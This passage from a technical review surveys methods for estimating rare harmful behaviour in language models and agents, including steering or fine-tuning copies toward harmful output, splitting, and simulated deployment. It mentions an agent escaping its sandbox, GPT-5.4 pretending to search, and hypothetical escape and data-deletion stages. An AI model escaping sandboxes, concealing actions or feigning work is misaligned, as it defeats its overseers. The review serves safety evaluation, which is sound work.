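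A strongly steered model produces many harmful outputs, but it also differs from the original in other ways. The method can limit these differences by mixing the steered and original probabilities at every token, or by letting the steered model write only the first part of an answer and having the original finish it. After the switch, the sampling probabilities are the same as the original model's, so the importance weight stops changing. The software tries combinations of steering strength, mixing and switching point on a tenth of the queries, chooses the one that best matches the weighted harmful outputs, and uses it for the rest.

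The main test used 313 harmful requests and five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, among them Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4. A judge model rated Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer as harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. Sampling from the altered copies gave similar estimates of each request's probability of a harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. In a second test, on flattery and invented facts in response to harmless questions, the reduction in samples was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

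The comparison provides little evidence about events rarer than that. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 direct samples will contain none, giving a reference count of zero. The paper left requests with a zero count out of the comparison, which biases the remaining reference values upward. It also reports much smaller estimates, including 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Direct sampling couldn't confirm an estimate that small, which could also result from an altered copy missing the main route to a harmful answer.

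A tester needs access to the model's internals, examples of the behaviour, and enough harmful outputs from the steered copies to choose the settings. An agent's developer has that access, but an outside auditor with only an ordinary interface to the model doesn't.

### Searching for a change in the weights

Yang and colleagues published Iterative Unalignment in September 2026. Instead of shifting activations along one direction, it trains a small set of additional parameters that change the model throughout. (These model weights have nothing to do with importance weights.) The training maximises

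surrogate − λ · divergence

The surrogate is a score that rises as the event becomes more likely, even in outputs where the event has not occurred. The divergence measures how far the copy's token probabilities have moved from the original's, summed over every token. Without this penalty, the copy would produce only the first route to the event that it found. The strength of the penalty, λ, rises when the effective sample size falls below a target and drops when the sample size exceeds the target.

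Training therefore needs no examples of the event, but the surrogate must cover all the important routes to it. If the surrogate also rewards harmless outputs, the tester wastes some samples, but if it omits one way of reaching the event, the penalty can't restore that route. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest a surrogate that rewards only the delete command, since every version of the event includes it. They have not tried this on an agent.

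The 319 test events involve text generated by GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. Most have the form "this word appears somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens", with probabilities down to one in a billion. Such artificial events are useful because their estimated probabilities can be checked. About a million ordinary rollouts give a precise reference value when the model's probabilities of the word first appearing at each token are added up.

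For words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million over 50 tokens, the method needed about 1,100 rollouts to come within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of repeated runs, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. Including training time, the saving was still about 950-fold. With only 128 rollouts, the method was typically off by up to a factor of 15 for events in the rarest range.

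The method saved less computing on more complicated events. At best, it used 35 times less computing than direct sampling for three words in a fixed order, and 11 times less for three words in any order, where the copy has to cover every ordering. For a three-word sequence with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, it used fewer samples than direct sampling but more than twice the computing, because of the training. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many rollouts as GPT-2 on comparable single words.

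The compute needed for training would matter more for agents. Each word required its own altered copy, trained on 38,400 rollouts. That many ordinary agent episodes would already contain about four occurrences of a 1-in-10,000 event. For an event with a probability of one in ten million, the same training would be well worth the compute, provided that a suitable surrogate exists. The surrogate in these tests was the average log-probability of the target word, but there is no equally obvious surrogate for an event such as "the agent conceals what it has done".

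### Sampling with a Markov chain

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that physicists use to study rare changes in molecules. It gives each finished output τ a score φ(τ) and samples from a tilted distribution, where τ has probability proportional to e^(−λφ(τ)) · π(τ). Changing λ shifts the sampling towards higher or lower scores. The importance weight depends only on the score and a normalising constant, so it doesn't gain a new factor with every token.

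However, there is no direct way to sample from the tilted distribution. The method starts with one output, cuts it at a random point and writes a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version according to a rule that, over many repetitions, produces outputs in the right proportions. This series of revisions is a Markov chain. The researchers run chains at several values of λ and combine the results into one estimate. They tested this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories, by estimating how often it produces text that is hard to read or has an unusually high or low probability.

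Each new version in the chain shares its beginning with the previous one, so the chain can stay among similar outputs for a long time. Yang and colleagues tested the method on five of their single-word events and gave it 1.38 times as much compute as Iterative Unalignment. The estimates below are for ten tokens from GPT-2 Small.

| True probability | Markov chain | Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|
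| 6.2 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 | 6.2 in 10,000 |
| 1.1 in 100,000 | 0.7 in 100,000 | 0.7 in 100,000 |
| 1.8 in a million | 0 | 2.4 in a million |
| 1.2 in 10 million | 0 | 0.9 in 10 million |
| 1.4 in 100 million | 0 | 1.3 in 100 million |

The chains never produced the three rarest words. Yang and colleagues warn that chains can miss an event and still pass the usual test of whether they have run long enough, so a developer who relied on that test could mistake these zeros for evidence of safety. But the comparison comes from the paper that introduced the competing method, Iterative Unalignment. The chains used the same untuned range of λ for every event, while Iterative Unalignment trained a new copy for each word. With better settings, the chains might have produced some of the missing words.

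### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have a less safe version of the model they want to test, such as the one from before its latest safety training. That version could serve as the proposal, but it may differ so much from the tested model that the importance weights become useless. Logit-path extrapolation, a 2026 method, avoids these weights. The tester blends the two models' logits (the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities) in several proportions for which the event is common, measures the event rate for each, and plots the logarithm of the rate against the proportion. If the points lie on a straight line, extending it to the safer model gives an estimate of that model's event rate.

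For example, in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare two secret codes in constant time. The unsafe alternative is an ordinary equality test, whose running time can reveal part of the secret. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model typically made this mistake in 2,000 rollouts, so the researchers could not tell whether fine-tuning had helped. They measured the failure rate at four points on a path from the fine-tuned model through the original and beyond it. A line through those points estimated both models' true failure rates to within a factor of about 2.5. This took 4,096 rollouts, about 87 times fewer than direct sampling.

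The line need not be straight. In the same example, it had already failed two points above the range used for the fit, and Reichherzer and colleagues attribute part of the success to luck. The approach is especially unreliable if the two models fail in different ways. Suppose the safer agent usually leaks a password through a log file and the less safe one through email. Email leaks become rarer along the path, and the line ends at the safer agent's rate of email leaks. It misses the log-file leaks because they never appear in the data.

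Reichherzer and colleagues developed ALE from this approach. It needs judged samples from only one point on the path, α*, where failures should be common but the line should still be straight. To choose α*, ALE draws outputs at many points and, without judging them, measures how far the token probabilities have moved from those of the less safe model. A judge then labels about 1,000 new outputs from α*.

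The slope of the line comes from the failures themselves. For each of them, the two models' token probabilities show how quickly that exact text would become more or less likely as one moves along the path. The average over all failures is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate:

s = d log p(α)/dα = E[ d log π_α(τ)/dα | Φ(τ) = 1 ]

The estimate for any other point β on the path is then p(β) ≈ p(α*) · e^(s(β − α*)). In the example, the chosen point α* was 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. The fine-tuned model is at β = −1, which is 5.5 units away, so an error of 0.2 in the slope s would change the estimate by a factor of three.

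Reichherzer and colleagues used ALE to estimate 41 failure rates, as low as a few in 100,000, in short code completions by versions of Qwen3-8B. Of these estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count. In the simpler tasks, ALE needed about 1,000 judged outputs and 2,500 unjudged ones per pair of models, while direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands. The tester needs the full token probabilities of both models. The safety fine-tune must also have changed the failure's rate, because otherwise reversing it will not make the failure common.

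The same outputs can also give an ordinary importance-sampling estimate, so the two approaches can be compared. In the table, an estimate of 1 would match the direct count. The second column gives the share of the model's real failures whose exact program also appeared among the altered model's failures. The rows are five of the twelve targets from the harder set of tasks, which asked for whole function bodies.

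| Failure rate by direct count | Failures reproduced | ALE's extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.8 in 10,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 1.1 in 1,000 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 3.9 in 1,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 1.9 in 10,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

The first row is a real case of missed routes. The altered model failed often, but never with the programs that the target model writes when it fails, so the importance-sampling estimate was about 77 times too low. The correct value was 1, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.008 to 0.02 because resampling the same batch can't account for failures missing from it. When the altered model reproduced at least 90% of the failures, importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

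ALE did well in the first row without having seen any of the relevant programs, so its accuracy there depended entirely on the assumption that the trend continues. In the second row, that assumption led to an estimate about eight times too low. A tester can't use the share of reproduced failures to choose between the methods, because that figure comes from the direct count that both methods are meant to replace. However, a large disagreement between the two estimates shows that at least one of them is wrong.

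### Why long episodes are harder

The weight of an episode is a product with one factor per step, so small differences between the two agents accumulate. Under the altered policy, the average of each factor π(aₜ | sₜ)/μ(aₜ | sₜ) is exactly 1, but the average of its square, the second moment, is larger than 1 whenever the two agents differ. If the steps are independent, the second moments multiply. With 1.01 at each step, we get:

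- 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 after 100 steps
- 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 after 1,000 steps
- 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁴³ after 10,000 steps

Even a small alteration can produce a second moment of 1.01. This happens, for example, if the original agent chooses between two harmless actions with equal probability and the copy chooses them 55% and 45% of the time. After 1,000 such choices, 21,000 episodes from the copy carry about as much information as one episode with no such differences. If an agent's step contains 200 tokens, as it may, the second moment per token would have to stay below about 1.00005 to keep the second moment for the step at 1.01.

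In real episodes the steps aren't independent. Yang and colleagues' exact formula multiplies the divergence at each token by the square of the weight accumulated so far. Each further difference between the copy and the original therefore counts for more when the original was already much more likely than the copy to produce the episode so far.

The growth comes from the differences, not from the length itself. The ideal copy has a constant weight over any number of steps. Suppose the original agent has a 1 in 100 million chance of issuing a forbidden command at each of 10,000 steps, so the event probability is about 1 in 10,000. A good practical copy would raise the chance per step to 1 in 10,000, keep all other actions in their original proportions, and act exactly like the original once the command has been issued.

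About 63% of the copy's episodes will contain the event. Their weights range from 0.0001 to 0.00027, depending on how late the command comes. The second moment of the weights is about 1.0001 per step, or 2.7 over the whole episode. With 100 episodes, the standard error is about 8.5% of the event probability, while direct sampling would need 1.4 million episodes for the same precision. The copy can therefore make the forbidden command 10,000 times as likely at every step, as long as it doesn't change the rest of the agent's behaviour.

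No current method achieves this kind of precision for an agent. Steering changes how a model writes all of its text, including its plans and ordinary commands. The penalty in Iterative Unalignment encourages precision. For single words with a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 350 rollouts at ten tokens, 260 at thirty and 1,100 at fifty. These results are encouraging, but fifty tokens is only about the length of one command with a short explanation.

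Extrapolation has no weights to degenerate, but it also has difficulty with long outputs. In ALE, the response of each failure is a sum over all its tokens, so a longer output adds random variation to the slope, and the formula multiplies that variation by the distance to the target. Reichherzer and colleagues also caution that longer outputs can distort the unjudged measurement that ALE uses to decide where to sample.

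Switching between the altered and the original agent would reduce this problem, because only the altered agent's steps contribute to the weight. Twenty altered steps would affect the weight no more in an episode of 10,000 steps than in one of 100. However, the tester would have to know which twenty steps to alter. For a single deletion command, they might be the steps where the agent first encounters a locked file, but a short run of altered steps would probably not have reproduced the long search that led OpenAI's agent out of its sandbox.

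## Splitting partial episodes and restarting from them

Splitting makes a rare event more common without altering the agent. The tester runs the agent many times, pauses every run at a checkpoint, and gives each partial episode a progress score that estimates how close it has come to the event. The tester then copies partial episodes with high scores, drops some of the others, and lets all the copies continue independently. Because the unaltered agent takes every action, there is no second policy to correct for, so splitting doesn't need the importance weights that degenerate over thousands of steps. Its own weights only record how much probability each copy represents, and they add up to about one however long the episode is.

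The language model tests described below used text outputs. For agents with tools, the evidence covers only restarting an agent from a recorded context, which is one part of the method.

### Dividing an event into stages

Suppose an agent escapes from its sandbox in four stages. It runs into a restriction, starts looking for a way round it, finds a weakness, and uses it. If A₁ to A₄ stand for reaching each stage, and an episode can reach a stage only after the earlier ones, the event probability is

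p = P(A₁) · P(A₂ | A₁) · P(A₃ | A₂) · P(A₄ | A₃)

If each of the four factors is 0.1, p is 1 in 10,000. The tester starts 1,000 episodes, and about 100 of them reach the first stage. The tester saves each of these at that point, draws 1,000 copies from them at random, and runs each copy until it reaches the second stage or the episode ends. About 100 reach the second stage, and the tester repeats the procedure for the last two stages. The estimate of p is the product of the four observed fractions.

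López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, apply splitting to failures in wireless networks. They give a standard approximation for its error, where pₖ is the probability of passing stage k and M is the number of partial runs at each stage:

Var(p̂)/p² ≈ Σₖ (1 − pₖ)/(pₖM)

In the example this is 4 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.036, a relative standard error of about 19%. Sampling n full episodes directly gives a relative variance of (1 − p)/(pn), so the same precision would require about 280,000 episodes. Splitting uses 4,000 partial runs, none longer than a full episode, so it needs at most one seventieth as much compute.

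This saving depends on where the tester places the stages. With stage probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.001, the event probability is still 1 in 10,000, but the relative error rises to about 100%. In 37% of experiments, none of the 1,000 runs would pass the last stage, and the estimate would be zero. The tester can split the hard stage in two or spend more runs on it. López and Azarbahram continue each stage until a set number of runs succeed. This stopping rule biases the estimate upward, but only by about 0.9% per stage if the tester waits for 100 successes and each run has a 0.1 probability of success.

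The formula also treats the stages as independent, but copies of the same partial episode share a history. In the example, the hundred or so episodes that end in an escape would descend from only about 37 of the 100 that passed the first stage. If an escape depends heavily on something that happened early, such as which files the agent read first, the real error will be larger than 19%.

The software must let the tester pause a run and resume copies of it from exactly the same state, each with fresh randomness and unaffected by the others. The stages must also cover every route to escape. If an agent escapes with its first command, the tester has to count that episode as passing all four stages at once, or the product of the stage probabilities will leave it out.

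### The weighted ensemble algorithm

In October 2026, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a form of splitting that researchers had developed in the 1990s to simulate proteins. It has no stages that a run must pass. It keeps a fixed number N of partial outputs, each with a weight that starts at 1/N, and repeats three operations:

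1. In propagation, the original model extends every partial output to the next checkpoint. The weights stay the same.
2. In binning, the algorithm sorts the partial outputs into groups with similar progress scores.
3. In resampling, it allots a number of copies to each occupied bin, usually the same number to all. It draws the copies from the bin's members with probabilities proportional to their weights, then divides the bin's total weight equally among them.

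After the last checkpoint, a judge examines the finished outputs, and the estimate is the total weight of those with the event.

For example, suppose that 990 of 1,000 partial outputs look ordinary at a checkpoint and ten look promising. Each bin receives 500 copies. An ordinary copy has a weight of 0.99/500, or 0.00198, and a promising one has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. If 50 of the promising copies end in the event and no ordinary ones do, the estimate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. Without copying, the tester would expect one event among the ten promising outputs.

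The estimate is correct on average for any choice of bins. If a bin has total weight W and receives m copies, each draw picks a partial output of weight w with probability w/W, and each copy carries weight W/m. The output therefore passes on an average weight of m · (w/W) · (W/m) = w. Resampling preserves probability on average, and the original model generates everything between resampling steps, so the estimate stays correct even if the algorithm changes its progress score halfway through an output.

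The bins do affect how far a single estimate strays from the truth. In the example, one event from the ordinary bin would add 0.00198 and triple the estimate. Liu and colleagues derive the variance for large N. It is about σ²/N, with

σ² = Σₖ Σ_b (π²/α) · (U + V)

The sums run over checkpoints k and bins b. For each bin, π is the original model's probability of producing a partial output in that bin, and α is the share of the copies that the bin receives. V measures how much the partial outputs in the bin differ in their true chance of ending in the event. U measures how much that chance still changes, on average, before the next checkpoint. A good progress score makes V small by grouping outputs with equal chances, even if it doesn't estimate those chances correctly.

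### What weighted ensemble gained in tests

The judge's score could serve as the progress score, but it measures harm already present in the text, and an output that later becomes harmful may contain none early on. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried using the model's activations. They grouped partial outputs with similar activations at early checkpoints, then used the judge's score from the eighth checkpoint on.

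The main test estimated how often the small story-writing model TinyStories-33M turns a given opening into a toxic story. Each run used 14,336 samples. The gain in the last column is the number of direct samples needed for the same precision, divided by the number weighted ensemble used.

| Progress score | Average estimate (reference: 1.24 in 100,000) | Runs that estimated zero | Gain over direct sampling |
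|---|---|---|---|
| Random bins | 2.14 in 100,000 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Judge's score throughout | 1.86 in 100,000 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then judge | 1.19 in 100,000 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Layers 3 and final, then judge | 1.25 in 100,000 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Layer 4, average of all tokens, then judge | 1.29 in 100,000 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

The best version about halved the number of samples needed, compared with a seventyfold reduction in the idealised example. With a poor score, splitting did worse than direct sampling. When the judge's score was used throughout, 97.3% of the finished outputs contained the event, but the estimates varied more than direct ones would have, so a tester who sees hundreds of events may still have a poor estimate of their probability.

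The averages in the table are less accurate than they look. The reference comes from 1,048,576 direct samples, which at that rate contain about 13 events, so its standard error is roughly 28%. Single runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 times the average estimate for the best version.

Liu and colleagues then tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples and five repetitions. The average estimates were off by 14% for disinformation, 16% for harassment and 26% for illegal goods. The first two events had probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, and direct sampling with the same budget would have an error of 16% to 19%, so splitting offers little benefit there. Illegal goods had a probability of only 0.25%, so direct sampling would produce fewer than three events on average and have an error of about 62%. The five weighted ensemble estimates had a standard deviation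 of about 27% of the reference value, though five repetitions are too few to measure that spread well.

The advantage is clearer when the developer redefines the event after the test. In another story experiment, Liu and colleagues lowered the judge's threshold, which raised the reference probability from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. They reused the old samples, and the versions that used activations gave estimates within about 2% of the new value. Two methods that had sampled from an altered model gave estimates about 60% too low, because the altered models had concentrated on outputs that met the old definition. Agent developers will probably revise their definitions often, as they discover new ways an agent can break a rule.

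### Splitting over inputs

Subset simulation is related to splitting and also breaks a rare event into stages, but it works on whole inputs. It draws a set of inputs, keeps the 10% that came closest to failure, and makes small random changes to them. It accepts a change only if the new input stays above the threshold that the kept inputs passed, then raises the threshold and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. For an agent, each changed input would normally require a new episode from the first step, whereas splitting avoids rerunning the beginning.

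The tester needs a measure of how close an input came to failure. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns this measure from examples. A neural network turns inputs into lists of numbers, and a score compares each new input with labelled failures and labelled normal cases. On a handwritten-digit classifier, SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of subset simulation with a hand-made score. For jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), it used the activations of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that detects harmful content. The score that worked best on digits did worse on jailbreaks, so the researchers had to choose another.

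In the jailbreak test, SCARCE estimated the probability of a harmful turn among users of whom a chosen fraction were attackers. It first estimated P(A), the probability that an input scores above a cut-off, and then corrected for the score's mistakes:

P(jailbreak) = P(A) · precision/recall

The average error was 2.6% when at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, but the reference values had an uncertainty of about 28%, so the test can't confirm an error that small. The correction also requires labelled jailbreaks from the kind of traffic under study, so a developer who has never observed the event couldn't calculate it.

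Under its assumptions, SCARCE guarantees that the running estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 times the true value, even if the tester stops early. This protects against large overestimates, but the estimate could still be dangerously low, for example if testing misses a whole class of failures.

RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs no labelled failures and no access to the model's internals. It draws a random list of numbers and uses the vocabulary of a second, open model to turn the list into a prompt. It then measures the target's response, for instance by its length, and changes the numbers that led to the longest responses. As few as 200 responses were enough to estimate a probability, and the tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimate applies to these artificial prompts, and the researchers warn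 against reading it as a rate in deployment. Length is also an unusually convenient measure, since a 5,000-token response is closer to 10,000 tokens than a 500-token response is, whereas there is no similar scale for how close an agent came to deleting data.

### Saving and copying an agent's environment

A tester can restart a text-only model from the text so far, but restarting an agent requires more than its transcript. The agent's next command may depend on files it changed an hour ago, programs still running, or a login that is about to expire. A tester can save a virtual machine with its files and running programs, but not an outside email server or website. If two copies of an episode share a database and one deletes a table, the other continues from a state that the original agent never produced, and the copies are no longer independent.

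Developers often replace such services with imitations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes tests of customer service agents that used this approach. Tools that only read information could stay live, while tools that change something returned invented responses in the right format. A batch of 100 episodes took less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls but did not cover lasting changes or side effects. If an agent cancels a customer's order and later acts on the cancellation, the test would need an imitation that stores the change.

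*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate imitation by OpenAI, which removes the last response from a recorded conversation and lets a new model continue from that point. OpenAI applied this to about 120,000 episodes in which its employees had used its coding agent. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could have caused the harm the researchers wanted to predict, so another language model wrote the tool responses. This second model could consult the original episode, a copy of the code from the time of the conversation, a database of past tool calls and responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in the copied code when they needed nothing from outside.

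To measure realism, Williams and colleagues showed a model the real and the simulated continuation of the same episode and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of the extra resources, and 49.5% of the time, about chance, when it had all of them. When GPT-5.4 continued its own earlier episodes, its rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the match as "just about, within error bars".

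This is restarting without splitting, because nobody copied the episodes closest to an event. A simulated environment like this makes splitting easier, since the tester can save and copy its files and the record of its past responses. But the simulator would have to stay consistent over thousands of steps, and the published test covered only the final turn of each episode.

Realism on ordinary episodes is also weak evidence that a simulator is accurate on rare events. The original episode helps the simulator less when the new agent takes a different path, and splitting is designed to follow unusual paths. Suppose an agent tries an exploit that would work in the real sandbox. If the simulator has no code to run and writes "permission denied" because that is the usual response, the estimated probability of an escape is zero. López and Azarbahram describe the same danger for learned simulators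 of networks, which can reproduce average behaviour while missing the rare paths that lead to failure.

Errors in the environment can matter more than the choice of starting points. In separate tests on ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues made their largest prediction error on a behaviour in which GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the real one, and calculate that without these differences every prediction would have been within a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has also warned that inconsistent tool responses can reveal to a model that it is in a test, which may change its behaviour.

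Continuing each recorded context once doesn't solve the problem of rarity either. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky contexts more heavily and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but leave this to future work.

### Events without an early sign

Splitting helps only if the tester can recognise that some partial episodes are closer to the event than others. When an agent spends an hour looking for weaknesses before it escapes, the tester has plenty to score, but there may be no warning signs to score if an agent suddenly deletes a directory during routine work.

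Suppose that half of all escapes follow the four stages described earlier and the other half come from a single command without warning, with each kind occurring in 1 in 20,000 episodes. There is only a 5% chance that any of the 1,000 first-stage episodes contains a sudden escape. Later stages hardly help, because the tester has stopped exploring the ordinary episodes in which most sudden escapes would happen. The estimate is therefore usually about half the true value. In the other 5% of experiments, one sudden escape counts as a thousandth of all episodes and makes the estimate about ten times too high. Averaging over many repeated experiments would eventually give the right answer, but measuring the sudden escapes this way would take as many episodes as direct sampling.

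Early signs of harm may appear outside the agent's words. The results with activations suggest that a model's internal state can distinguish promising outputs before the judge sees any harm. Signs may also be in the environment, such as a readable password file that the agent has not yet opened. A tester who knows about the file can include it in the progress score. If the score is based only on the agent's words, it can't distinguish episodes with the file from those without it, and the algorithm may drop the ones with the file.

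### Training from saved states

Saved states can also provide the training signal that ordinary episodes lack. If all 16 episodes in a group start from a saved state in which the agent has a 10% chance of causing the event, 81% of groups contain both clean and dangerous episodes. For groups of 16 ordinary episodes, where the event occurs in 1 in 10,000, the figure is 0.16%. The shared beginning helps with credit assignment.

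A developer can use the near-failure states to compare policies before any training. López and Azarbahram propose running each candidate policy from the same states and measuring how often it goes on to the next stage. For an agent, that might mean comparing two versions from the moment the sandbox blocks a request. The comparison covers only situations the old agent reached, so a new version that gets into other dangerous situations could still look safe.

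*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method called RARE, which keeps an archive of states that the agent has visited. During learning, RARE restores one of these states and trains on the episode that follows. It adds a state to the archive if the state is unfamiliar or if the agent's predicted reward jumps there. In the experiments, learning stopped every 10,000 episodes for an evaluation stage, in which RARE reduced the archive to a fixed size and ran the current policy repeatedly from each remaining state.

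These runs show where the policy does badly, but some situations are hopeless for any policy. RARE therefore estimates the regret at each state s:

R̂(s) = E_best(s) − E_π(s)

E_π(s) is the current policy's result from that state, such as its chance of reaching the goal, and E_best(s) is the best earlier result from any similar state. If there is no earlier result, RARE sets E_best(s) to the maximum of 1. One variant of the method starts more episodes where regret is high, while the other uses experience from those episodes more often when updating the network. Both keep using the original starting points so that the agent doesn't forget its actual task.

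Gros and colleagues tested RARE in two small simulated worlds. In Racetrack, an agent steers a car across a grid to a finish line without hitting a wall, and acceleration sometimes fails at random. In MiniGrid, the agent must avoid moving obstacles and open a door to reach a goal. On one Racetrack map, ordinary deep Q-learning (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) reached the goal in 50% of episodes. Go-Explore, which restarts from the states it has seen least often, reached it in 65%, and RARE in 74%. On the simplest of the three main maps, RARE did about as well as the other methods. In MiniGrid, deep Q-learning never found the goal, and RARE did better than Go-Explore. The averages leave out training runs in which the agent never reached the goal.

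A further experiment tested whether the regret estimate was useful by adding to a map a narrow area where even a good driver often crashes. Without the estimate, the method kept returning to this area after the agent had little left to learn there. With the estimate, it moved on, and the finished agent performed better. The equivalent mistake with an office agent would be to restart it after it has emailed a confidential file. The agent could learn much more by restarting just before the email, when it can still decide not to send the file.

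Failures were common in these experiments. Even RARE's agent missed the goal in 26% of episodes on the map above. Episodes lasted at most 100 or 200 steps, and the software could restore a state from a few numbers, such as the car's position and speed. RARE also uses those numbers to decide which states are similar. No comparably simple measure of similarity exists for two computers full of files or two long transcripts.

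Restarts also change what the training optimises. RARE improves the agent's results from a chosen mixture of states, some of which the agent may rarely reach in ordinary work. To lower the event probability itself, a developer would have to weight each restart by the chance of reaching that state, which splitting provides. In the four-stage example, the states saved after the second stage together represent 1% of ordinary episodes. This weighting makes the average safety update as small as under direct sampling, but less noisy. Unweighted restarts give dangerous situations more influence than their frequency warrants, which a developer may well prefer when one event could do serious damage.

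## Estimating failure rates across many different tasks

Importance sampling and splitting mostly explore what an agent might do on a task the tester has already chosen. When the danger depends on which task the agent gets, the tester has to learn about tasks outside the test set. If the tester can describe exactly how inputs arise, a program can search for dangerous ones and then correct the estimated failure rate for having oversampled them. Otherwise, the tester must extrapolate from a sample of tasks.

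Nearly all the evidence on both approaches concerns single text outputs. The exception is a small simulated grid in which an agent walks to a goal.

### Elicitation probability

If a tester gives a model the same input x many times, some share of the responses may contain the event. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this share, in the limit of many repetitions, the elicitation probability of x:

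p(x) = E[ Φ(τ) | x ]

The event probability in deployment is the average of p(x) over all tasks, and it can be low even when a few tasks are dangerous. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000, but all the risk comes from one kind of task that makes up a thousandth of the total and has an elicitation probability of 10%. A company that gives its agent this task every day will see the event about every ten days, when the average would have led it to expect one event in 27 years.

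The risk can also be spread across many tasks. If 100,000 tasks each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, no single task looks dangerous, but running each task once would produce about ten events.

### Searching a known distribution of inputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), the first work of this kind on language models, compares four methods for estimating how often a random input leads a model to output one particular token. The model always picks its most probable next token, so each input's elicitation probability is either 0 or 1.

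Two of their methods use importance sampling, but they alter the inputs rather than the model. The first calculates which tokens at each input position tend to raise the model's score for the target token, and samples those tokens more often. It treats each position separately, so it misses cases that depend on a combination of tokens, such as when a model produces the target only if the last two input tokens are the same. The second uses a Markov chain to search for whole inputs with a high score, and can find such combinations.

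The other two methods can estimate the event's probability even if it never occurs in the sample. The simpler one measures how far the target token's score falls below the winning score on ordinary inputs, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and calculates the chance of a gap of zero or less. The other splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs then give a million combinations, some of which may produce the target token even if none of the real inputs did.

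Wu and Hilton tested the methods on very small models of one, two or four layers, using eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal strings and shuffled English words. The target tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. Both forms of importance sampling did better than the methods based on activations, and the normal distribution method was barely better than always guessing the same number. The position-by-position method did best on the smaller models, and the Markov chain method did best on the larger ones.

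The ranking also changed with the inputs. On one small model, the position-by-position method had a higher (worse) loss than the Markov chain for hexadecimal strings, 3.7 against 2.2, but a lower loss for text in all capitals, 3.2 against 6.6. These losses make all four methods look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers adjusted the estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Without the adjustment, any estimate of zero would have had an infinite loss.

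The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, is nevertheless more interested in the activation methods, and hopes eventually to train models against such estimates. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input irreversibly. Searching for an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. ARC also concedes that single tokens are an unrealistic target, because a developer could block a dangerous token with a filter. ARC is worried about behaviour that involves long outputs and interaction with the world.

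Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied input search to full answers in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with variables, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. The small but capable models they tested got well over 99% of the versions right for most problems.

The remaining errors were concentrated in particular versions of the problems. In one problem, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. About 82% of the errors that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made on this problem came from versions where the fraction was 2/7. In one of these, the model correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls but then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The other two models' errors were concentrated in a similar way on other problems.

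Kim and colleagues find such weak spots with the cross-entropy method, which repeats a short cycle ten times:

1. Draw a batch of inputs, at first with all values equally likely.
2. Run the model on them and keep the inputs on which it fails.
3. Make the values that are common among the failures more likely in the next batch.

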